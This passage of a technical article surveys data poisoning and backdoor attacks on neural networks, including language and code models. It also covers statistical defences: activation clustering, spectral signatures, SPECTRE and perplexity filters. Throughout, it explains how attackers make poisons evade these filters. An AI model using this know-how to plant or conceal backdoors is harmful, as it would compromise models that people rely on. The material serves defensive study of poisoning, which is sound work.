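# Limits of statistical anomaly detection against training-data poisons made to look ordinary

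## Poisoned training data and the idea of filtering it out

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters examples already there, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Each added or altered example is called a poison. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, was against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to a taxonomy of machine-learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025).

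An obvious defence is to clean the data before training on it, which NIST calls data sanitization. NIST's rationale is that poisons typically differ from the samples that attackers do not control. When they do, a statistical filter can find and delete the outliers. The defence depends entirely on that difference, so attackers have a strong incentive to make it small.

### How a poison changes a model

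A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets those values from examples. In the simplest case each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label that gives the right answer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal of training in its standard form:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

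Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ inputs, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the prediction of a network with parameters $\Theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. Language models learn in much the same way. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so nobody has to label the data by hand.

The training loss is a sum with one term for each example, and it doesn't depend on where an example came from. An attacker who gets ten examples into the data adds ten terms, and training adjusts the parameters to fit them along with the rest. A large network can usually fit a few peculiar examples and still do well on everything else.

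Attackers poison training data for different purposes. An availability attack aims to ruin the model's overall accuracy. In an early case described by NIST, attackers planted spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that the spam filter began to reject legitimate mail. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because standard performance figures drop. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a particular feature, called the trigger, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides attacks in the same way and notes that both targeted and backdoor attacks preserve performance on clean data. Backdoor attacks are more flexible than targeted ones because the attacker can reuse the trigger on inputs that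 did not exist when the model was trained.

### A patch and a false label

Gu and colleagues built what became the standard example of a backdoor. They copied some images from a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, brightened one corner pixel that is dark in every genuine image, and gave the copies a false label. Then they trained networks on the originals and the copies. A network trained only on the originals misread 0.5% of clean digits, and the poisoned networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the bright pixel was present, the poisoned networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

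A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The poisons were stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. After training, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the poisons. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Testing on clean images would not have exposed the backdoor, because none of them contains the square.

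The attack success rate measures how well such an attack works. It is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, these test inputs all contain the trigger.

An image of a stop sign with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit" is easy to spot as a poison if someone looks at it, because the patch is visible and the label is wrong. Later attacks removed one or both of these clues. Clean-label poisons, for example, have labels that a careful human would accept as correct.

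### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do, and the one in *BadNets* gives the attacker a lot of control. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hands all of the training to a dishonest firm, and in some of the digit experiments they changed the training settings as well as the data. A data filter would do little for that customer, because the dishonest firm would be running it.

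Filtering makes sense when the attacker controls only some of the data and none of the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker who cannot see the model or the genuine training data and can add only a few examples. They attacked a face-recognition system trained on around 600,000 images. Five poisoned examples were enough to make the system mistake one chosen person for another in all ten trials. With about 50, a pair of glasses worked as a trigger roughly 90% of the time.

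*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned examples into training data. The first is to buy expired domains. Some large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The buyer could change the images but not their captions, which are stored in the list. The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. The edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. As of 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

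*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same threat model to language models that act on a user's computer. The attacker can only add documents, amounting to at most 0.1% of the pretraining text (the huge, mostly scraped corpus on which a language model first trains). The attacker knows neither the model's design nor the later stages of training.

Someone also has to present the trigger, so NIST classes backdoors as attacks that need control of test inputs as well as training data. That requirement has weakened, because some triggers appear without the attacker supplying them. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the names of a film and a phone as triggers, so ordinary people writing about either would set off the backdoor. Hu and colleagues chose text that already occurs on a particular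 victim's machines.

The defender has the full training set and can train models on it, but does not know whether any examples are poisoned, how many are, or what the trigger is.

### Scores and thresholds

An anomaly detector has two parts. One is an outlier score $s(x)$, a number that says how unusual an example $x$ is. The other is a threshold $\tau$. The filter removes every example with $s(x) > \tau$. Two rates describe the result:

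$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{poisons removed}}{\text{all poisons}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{clean examples removed}}{\text{all clean examples}}$$

Lowering the threshold can raise the true and false positive rates but never reduces them, so a defender who lowers it to remove more poisons may also remove more clean data. Anyone with a sample of clean data can estimate the false positive rate in advance. The true positive rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the poisons, which the attacker chooses.

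Chen and colleagues ran an early test of filtering against their own attacks. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel to get a mean image $\bar{x}$ and scored each image by its distance from it, $s(x) = \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2$. They then discarded the farthest 5%, roughly 30,000 images, which they considered a large cut for a practical detector. The filter removed none of the poisons from two of their most powerful attacks, while discarding 5% of the images at random would, on average, have removed one poison in twenty.

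In one of the attacks, the poisons were photographs of a real face, altered very slightly and labeled with another person's name. The distance ignores the name, so these poisons score much like ordinary photographs. In the other attack, the researchers blended a pair of glasses into each face so faintly that people struggle to see them, which changes a small patch of pixels slightly. Differences in lighting and background between unpoisoned photographs can easily be larger. The test is therefore evidence against one crude score, but it provides little evidence about what a better one could do.

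### Better measures of strangeness

A better score needs a better description of the example than its raw pixels. Neural networks supply one. A network computes its answer in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The $w_i$ and $b_i$ are parameters, $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function, and $a_0$ is the input. The list $a_i$ is the network's representation of the input at layer $i$. Training tends to give similar representations to inputs that matter in similar ways for the task, even when their pixels have little in common. A trigger strongly affects a poisoned network's output, and it can also visibly change the representation. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons near the end of their traffic-sign network that became active if and only if the trigger was in the picture.

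For text there is a simpler score. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how badly those predictions fared over a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A value of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 20 possibilities. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random strings.

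*BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text, uses perplexity as a filter by flagging any sentence that scores higher than 95% of a sample of clean sentences. This threshold fixes the false positive rate at about 5%, provided that later clean text resembles the sample, but it does not guarantee any particular true positive rate.

Wallace and colleagues created poisons that never mentioned the trigger phrase, so a defender could not find them by searching for it, but many were garbled. The researchers ranked training examples by perplexity, and separately by how close their representations were to those of misclassified test inputs. With these rankings, a defender could easily find about half of the poisons, but had to inspect a large portion of the training set to find 90% of them.

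### Three senses of "ordinary"

So far "ordinary" has covered several different properties, and a poison can have one of them without the others.

A poisoned example may look ordinary to a human reader, who sees nothing wrong with its text or label. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), for example, tested for this by measuring perplexity and counting grammatical errors. On two datasets, its poisons scored better on both measures than those of rival attacks. Three annotators also judged whether sampled poisons carried the right label. But text that looks normal to a reader can still strongly affect a model. Hu and colleagues wrote poisons in the form of everyday technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated in free prose the association the attacker wanted the model to learn. A reader who stopped to ask what such a document recommended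 might well object to it. These poisons made up 0.1% of the training text of a model with 4 billion parameters. The trained model was then given test prompts that contained an everyday trigger, and for 92.7% of those prompts it issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

A poisoned example may also look ordinary in a model's representations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each example, because its list falls among those of clean examples. The attack can still work. NIST cites experiments on malware classifiers in which two filters that examine representations, spectral signatures and activation clustering, proved ineffective against clean-label backdoor poisons. The poisons looked normal by those filters' measures, but the classifier trained on them had a backdoor.

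Finally, an example may be ordinary in its effect, meaning that the model trained on it behaves as it would have without it. Some very strange text is ordinary in this sense. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made poisons that began like a real document and then switched to random tokens, which any reader would notice. The researchers saw no successful backdoor with 100 of these poisons in the training data, but 250 were enough.

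An attacker can try to make poisons look normal to readers and to representation-based filters, but the attack succeeds only if the trained model behaves differently on some inputs. These may be a very small share of all possible inputs, which makes the change hard for a defender to find. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5%, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

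### Oddities that nobody planted

A filter that removes unusual examples will also remove some that have nothing to do with an attack, such as accidental label errors. Carlini and colleagues point out that large networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise, while a tiny amount of adversarial noise can cause targeted mistakes. Random errors push the parameters in many directions and mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker's poisons push in the same direction. A filter's success at finding annotators' mistakes is therefore not evidence that it can find poisons.

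Web pages often contain low-quality text, such as broken machine translation, menus and lists of keywords. Much of it also has high perplexity, and a developer may be glad for a filter to remove it.

Losing rare but genuine examples does more harm. A post in a dialect with few writers or a scan of an uncommon disease can score as high as any poison, yet the model may have no other source for what it contains. Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work on image datasets that careless filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". A deleted menu and a deleted dialect post count equally toward the false positive rate, so two filters with the same rate can do very different amounts of damage.

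An example is a poison if an attacker put it in the training data for a purpose, and that purpose is often not visible in the example. One photograph labeled with the wrong name is most likely a clerical error, but Chen and colleagues got their 100% success rate with five slightly altered copies of one photograph, all labeled with the same wrong name.

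## Finding poisons in a model's internal representations

A network that has learned a poisoned photograph's wrong label must process the photograph in a way that produces that label. This processing may reveal the poison even if the label looks like a clerical error. Several defences therefore train a model on the suspect data, compute its representation of every training example, and search those representations for poisons. They assume that poisons and clean examples form distinct groups in the model's internal representations, an assumption called latent separability.

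### Why a mislabelled poison tends to stand apart

Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured mark to some photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". The training data also contain thousands of photographs of unmarked trucks labelled "truck". To fit both sets of photographs, the network must weight the mark heavily enough to override everything else in the picture.

The last step of a typical classifier shows how much weight that is. It multiplies the final representation by a list of weights for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Let $h$ be the representation of an unmarked truck and $h + \delta$ the representation of the same truck with the mark. Leaving out constant terms, the network answers "deer" for the marked truck only if

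$$(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot \delta \;>\; (w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{deer}}) \cdot h$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the network recognised the unmarked truck. The mark has to shift the representation enough to cancel that margin, so a more obvious truck needs a larger shift. The network can still keep what it computed about wheels and windscreens, so a marked truck can have truck features plus a strong extra signal, neither of which is typical of deer.

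He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, looked for such groups in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They tried two common attacks and plotted the target class in two dimensions. Most of the poisons clustered apart from the clean images. Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate gaps, but the researchers also measured distances. Poisons made from images near the centre of their true class tended to end up farther from the target class, which is consistent with the argument above. An attacker can use this finding to pick borderline images instead.

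However, this separation is only a tendency. The training loss depends on the network's final answer, so a network that gave marked trucks the same representation as deer would fit the data just as well. Some attackers design their poisons to make these representations match.

### Activation clustering

If poisons form a separate group, the simplest approach is to split each class in two and check whether one part is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data and record the output of its last hidden layer for every training example. They group these outputs by class and compress each one to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers are less informative. Then they run k-means on each class. It places two centres among the examples, assigns each example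 to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps.

This algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a further test. The researchers proposed three:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned class split into a large clean part and a small poisoned one. A defender who is confident that an attacker controls at most, say, 15% of a class can treat any smaller cluster as poison.
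- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score suggests that there really are two groups.
- Remove one cluster, train a new network without it, and let that network classify the removed examples. If the cluster contained marked trucks, the new network has never learned about the mark and will mostly call them trucks. If it contained real deer, the network will mostly agree with the label.

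The third test worked best. The researchers divided the number of removed examples that the new network assigned to their given label by the number it assigned to the most common other class. Across ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test requires an extra training run.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. The clustering made no errors on traffic signs and film reviews. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class, or drew the poisons from several classes at once. But all of these attacks were large, with poisons making up roughly a tenth to a third of the target class. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a backdoor with 10% or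 less.

The silhouette score was less reliable, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found more overlap in a study of natural backdoors, which are input patterns that act as triggers in models nobody has poisoned. Many sets of only clean images scored higher than sets that included images with such a pattern. The study did not test whether the score can find poisoned training data, but it suggests that ordinary variety within a class can produce two well-separated clusters.

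### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example an outlier score instead of splitting the class. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisons.
2. For each class, collect the representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from a late layer and subtract their mean $\bar{h}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most. In matrix terms, this is the top singular vector.
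4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, $s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects there.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The third step works because a group of poisons far from the clean examples stretches the data along the line between the two groups. This stretching is the "spectral signature". In one experiment, adding poisoned photographs of cars to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value, which measures how much the data vary along $v$, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

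The researchers tested 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisons added to the 5,000 clean images of the target class. The filter removed every poison in 20 of the 36 tests, and in the worst test it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger was never more than 1.5 percentage points more effective than on a network trained only on clean data. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to see whether more variety would hide the poisons, and the filter removed all the poisons from that class.

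The defence discards a lot of clean data. A defender who expects up to 250 poisons removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The networks still classified about 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, so removing these images did little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10. But accuracy on a standard test set is a poor measure of the effect of losing rare but genuine examples.

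### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also worked out a condition under which their filter succeeds. Let $\mu_D$ be the mean representation of the clean examples in a class, $\mu_W$ the mean representation of the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ the share of the class that is poison. Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The condition is

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

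When this condition holds, some threshold along $v$ catches all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisons and flags less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples.

The constant 6 can be checked in two steps. Write $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$. The first step is to show that $v$ points sufficiently towards the poisons. Along any direction $u$ of length one, the mixed data have a variance of at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u \cdot \Delta)^2$. Along the line between the means, they have a variance of at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, it must do at least as well, which gives

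$$(v \cdot \Delta)^2 \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\Big(6 - \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The last inequality uses the assumption that less than half of the class is poison. The two means are therefore at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution shape. At most a share $\varepsilon$ of a group can lie more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the group's mean. The gap between the two groups' means is just wide enough to fit two such distances, so a threshold between the means separates the groups, except for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each.

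The published proof gives the bound in the first step as $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which is too weak for the second step, but the preceding line yields $4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. The filter also measures distances from the mean of the whole class. The poisons pull this mean towards themselves, which reduces the usable gap. With this shift included, a constant of 6 is enough for poison shares up to about 5%, but a 10% share needs about 7.4. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and their finite-sample version uses 10.

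With $\sigma = 1$, distances are in units of the largest standard deviation. For the guarantee to apply, the means must be at least about 11 units apart at a poison share of 5%, 24.5 at 1%, and about 4,900 for 250 poisons among a billion examples. The required distance grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so an attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisons can place them ten times farther out before the guarantee applies.

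The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for very oddly distributed data. If both groups were bell-shaped and equally wide in every direction, and the sample were large enough, a distance of about 5 would suffice at 1% poison, instead of 24.5. The theorem gives no guarantee that the filter would catch 250 poisons in a billion if they were closer than 4,900, but the filter might still catch them.

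The bell-shaped example also shows a practical weakness, because real representations vary more in some directions than in others. Poisons add a variance of only $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the direction that separates them from clean examples. If clean examples vary more than that in another direction, $v$ may point in that direction instead.

### SPECTRE

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 using 125 poisoned images, with a single altered pixel as the trigger. The backdoor worked 63% of the time at first, and 83% of the time after they filtered the data with spectral signatures and retrained the model. The filter had removed clean images and left the poisons in place. With about 500 poisons, the filter eliminated the backdoor completely, but it failed with between 64 and 256, even though the attack was at least partly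 effective at those numbers.

At 250 poisons, this result seems to conflict with the earlier ones, in which the filter removed most of the poisons. The trigger and the classes differed, so the limit evidently depends on the attack. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise warns that representations of poisoned and clean images may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

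SPECTRE corrects for the uneven spread of the clean data by a rescaling called whitening. If the clean examples have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together), then

$$\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

gives the clean data a variance of one in every direction. Any direction with much more variance than that is suspicious. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. An ordinary estimate of $\Sigma$ would include the poisons and so shrink the very direction that exposes them. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator instead, one that limits how far a small share of corrupted points can distort the result.

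The guarantee for such estimators assumes bell-shaped clean data and a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of coordinates. Here each representation had 4,096 coordinates and each class only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to $k$ dimensions, choosing $k$ automatically. No single value of $k$ worked in every test. If $k$ is too small, the reduction can discard the direction that separates the poisons, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable.

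After whitening, each example receives the score

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde{h}^{\top} Q\, \tilde{h}}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

where $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of all the whitened data and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is just the squared distance from the centre, divided by $k$. With a very large $\alpha$ it becomes the squared projection on the single top direction, as in spectral signatures. The researchers used $\alpha = 4$, which gives weight to several strong directions at once. This helps when the poisons do not all lie along one line, for example because different poisons carry different triggers. As before, the defender removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisons and retrains.

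The table shows the attack success rate after each defence for two of the triggers Hayase and colleagues tested. The periodic trigger is a faint regular pattern across the whole image.

| Trigger | Poisons | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
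| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

The clustering column tests a variant of the 2018 method. The defence removed examples at random from one of the two clusters, and the researchers specified which one. Even with this help, which a real defender would not get, the defence failed.

Much of SPECTRE's advantage came from its robust covariance estimate. With 250 periodic poisons, whitening with that estimate caught 248, compared with 105 for an ordinary covariance matrix. SPECTRE also removed every poison in nine tests with one family of clean-label attacks.

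SPECTRE had less consistent results in an outside test. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against attacks on dataset distillation, a technique that compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. On a third dataset its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the experimenters had restricted it to the target class. Dataset distillation is an unusual setting, but the result suggests that whitening helps only when there is a usable difference between poisoned and clean examples.

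### What the defender has to supply

All three methods start from a model trained on the suspect data. That model may contain the backdoor, so it isn't safe to deploy, and the defender normally has to retrain it after filtering. The defender also has to choose which layer's representations to examine. Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer where their filter removed the most poisons on average, but a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't make that comparison.

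The methods also need class labels, so that they can compare deer only with deer and keep the differences between deer and trucks out of the calculation. Most examples in each class must be clean, because if poisons outnumbered them, the clean examples would be the outliers. An attacker with a few hundred poisons could outnumber the clean examples in a class that has only a hundred, even if the poisons were a tiny share of the whole dataset.

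Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also require a guess at the poisoning rate. Too low a guess leaves poisons in the data, and too high a guess discards clean examples. If there are no poisons, spectral signatures still remove the same number of examples from each class. The experiments largely avoided this problem by basing the number of removals on the true number of poisons. Hayase and colleagues reduced the guesswork by using the average SPECTRE score to identify the class the attacker had targeted, and were right in every test where the attack had a success rate above 33%.

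### Language models have no classes

Each document that a language model trains on contains thousands of next-token predictions, each with tens of thousands of possible answers, so documents have no class label, such as "deer", within which to look for outliers. Researchers who apply these filters to language models usually compute one representation for each passage and compare all the passages with one another instead.

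Searching the whole dataset instead of one class makes the problem harder in two ways. First, the poisons become a smaller share of the data. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisons are about 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset, so the separation condition would require about three times the distance. Second, the clean data vary much more because they now include differences between topics. This increases the spread $\sigma$, and the required distance rises in proportion.

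*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on two models that suggest code to programmers, one based on GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, an older design used in a Microsoft product. The poisons taught the models to suggest either a weak encryption mode or an outdated security protocol. Some attacks targeted all code files, and others only the files of particular projects. The researchers let the defender calibrate the filters on the attacker's own poisons, which is a large advantage. Each cell in the table below gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

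| Model | Files attacked | Bad suggestion | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All | Encryption | 86.0% / 81.0% | 80.0% / 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | All | Protocol | 75.0% / 45.0% | 43.0% / 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | Encryption | 92.3% / 41.2% | 82.7% / 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | Protocol | 73.0% / 42.9% | 57.0% / 57.2% |
| Pythia | All | Encryption | 100.0% / 87.5% | 39.0% / 54.8% |
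| Pythia | All | Protocol | 100.0% / 33.6% | 98.0% / 20.5% |
| Pythia | Targeted | Encryption | 100.0% / 54.9% | 42.3% / 50.1% |
| Pythia | Targeted | Protocol | 99.7% / 44.5% | 100.0% / 17.8% |

In six of the eight tests, spectral signatures did no better than flagging files at random, which would give equal true and false positive rates. Activation clustering always beat chance, but it would have discarded at least a third of the clean data.

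The two successes of spectral signatures fit the idea that a poison is easier to detect when it has to override what the model already does, though eight tests are too few to settle the matter. Before the attack, Pythia gave the outdated protocol almost no probability, so the poisons had to change its behaviour a lot. GPT-2 already gave the protocol a probability of about 21%, because real programmers still use it, so a weaker signal may have been enough for the attack to work. The encryption attack on Pythia had little effect in most versions, which would leave little for a filter to find.

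A later study of code models is more encouraging for most of the attacks it tested. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on about 3 GB of Python code, roughly 2% of it poisoned. They represented each file by the model's last hidden state, averaged over up to 2,048 token positions, and scored longer files by their most unusual chunk. For nine of ten attacks, discarding the 2% of files with the highest scores removed more than half of the poisons. Between 70 and 82% of the discarded files were poisons, so the filter removed well under 1% of the clean data. The exception was an elaborate attack in which the trigger itself encodes what the model should suggest. For that attack, the same 2% cut removed 31% of the poisons, and removing 80% would have required discarding about two-thirds of the dataset.

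But the filter was probably not detecting the backdoor. For most attacks, the researchers had made the poisons by copying 40 ordinary files about 200 times each, with small changes. The unaltered originals scored about as high as the poisoned copies, and some harmless files that contained the trigger scored very low. The researchers then ran the filter on a version of the attack with almost no near-duplicates. This time, discarding 2% of the data removed about 1.6% of the poisons, slightly fewer than discarding files at random would have. Removing 80% of the poisons would have required discarding 86% of the data.

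When the researchers repeated six attacks without duplicates, two lost most of their effect. In the other four, the model still produced the insecure code in 46 to 64% of its completions when the trigger was present. Against the versions with duplicates, a defender could have used a simple search for near-identical files, which does not require a trained model.

Averaging may partly explain why the filter missed the poisons. If a poison changes the representation at ten positions out of 2,000, the average moves by only a two-hundredth of that change, while differences in what the programs do can affect every position. Rubel and colleagues tested only the last hidden state and accept that another representation might work better. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose one.

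## Poisons whose labels are correct

The filters in the previous section worked best when a false label forced the network to override the picture's content. An attacker can avoid this conflict by using correctly labeled poisons. Such an attack also requires less access. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) pointed out that an attacker can leave altered images on the web, wait for someone to scrape them, and let an honest annotator label them.

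### What counts as a correct label

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses the usual test for a clean-label poison, which is that its label must look correct to a human. *MetaPoison* (2020) also requires the image to appear unmodified.

An image with invisible changes passes both tests. Researchers usually enforce invisibility by limiting how much any pixel may change, often to 8 or 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This limit stands in for human judgement. Turner and colleagues, who used a different measure of distance, found that larger changes made the labels less plausible, so they chose a limit at which every image they inspected still matched its label. People are poor at spotting changes this small. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed over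 86% of the poisons whose content had been altered but whose labels had not.

If a photograph of a dog has a chequered square in one corner and is labelled "dog", the label is correct, but anyone can see that something is wrong with the picture. Shafahi and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photos that include Alice. The label "Alice" would be true but incomplete, and most annotators would accept it.

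An attacker might also plant unaltered photographs, chosen for their effect on the model. These are clean-label poisons too, even though an innocent contributor might have uploaded the same photographs. Attacks in published experiments tend to combine selection with some alteration. Wicked Oddities, an attack that Han and colleagues tested, selects the most useful images of a class and then adds a trigger to them.

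### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a model to misclassify one particular photograph, the target $t$. Suppose it shows a fish and the attacker wants the answer "dog". The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, $b$, and looks for a poison $p$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x) - h(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's representation of image $x$. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in the network's representations. The second keeps it close to the dog in pixels, and $\beta$ sets the balance. An annotator sees a dog and labels it "dog". To fit that label, the model has to extend its "dog" region to a point right next to the fish, and the fish often ends up inside it.

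The attack works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a trained network, freezes most of it, and trains only the last layer on new data. The frozen layers don't change, so the poison's representation stays close to the target's. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, a single poison among 1,801 training images always succeeded, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The attack was easier than usual in this task because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training examples and could fit almost any label.

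When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, a single poison failed. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's representation moved back among those of the dogs, while the target's stayed where it was. To prevent this, they used about 50 poisons made from different photographs and blended a faint copy of the target into each one.

Later attacks surround the target instead of colliding with it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach to attack models whose details the attacker does not know. Suppose the target's representation is a weighted average of the poisons' representations, $h(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i h(p_i)$, with positive weights that add up to one. A last layer prefers "dog" to "fish" when $w \cdot h + c > 0$, for some weights $w$ and constant $c$. Then

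$$w \cdot h(t) + c = \sum_i \lambda_i \big(w \cdot h(p_i) + c\big)$$

If the model classifies every poison as "dog", each term on the right is positive, so it must also classify the target as "dog". *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) refines the idea by placing the target near the centre of the poisons, which makes the attack more tolerant of error.

### Gradient matching

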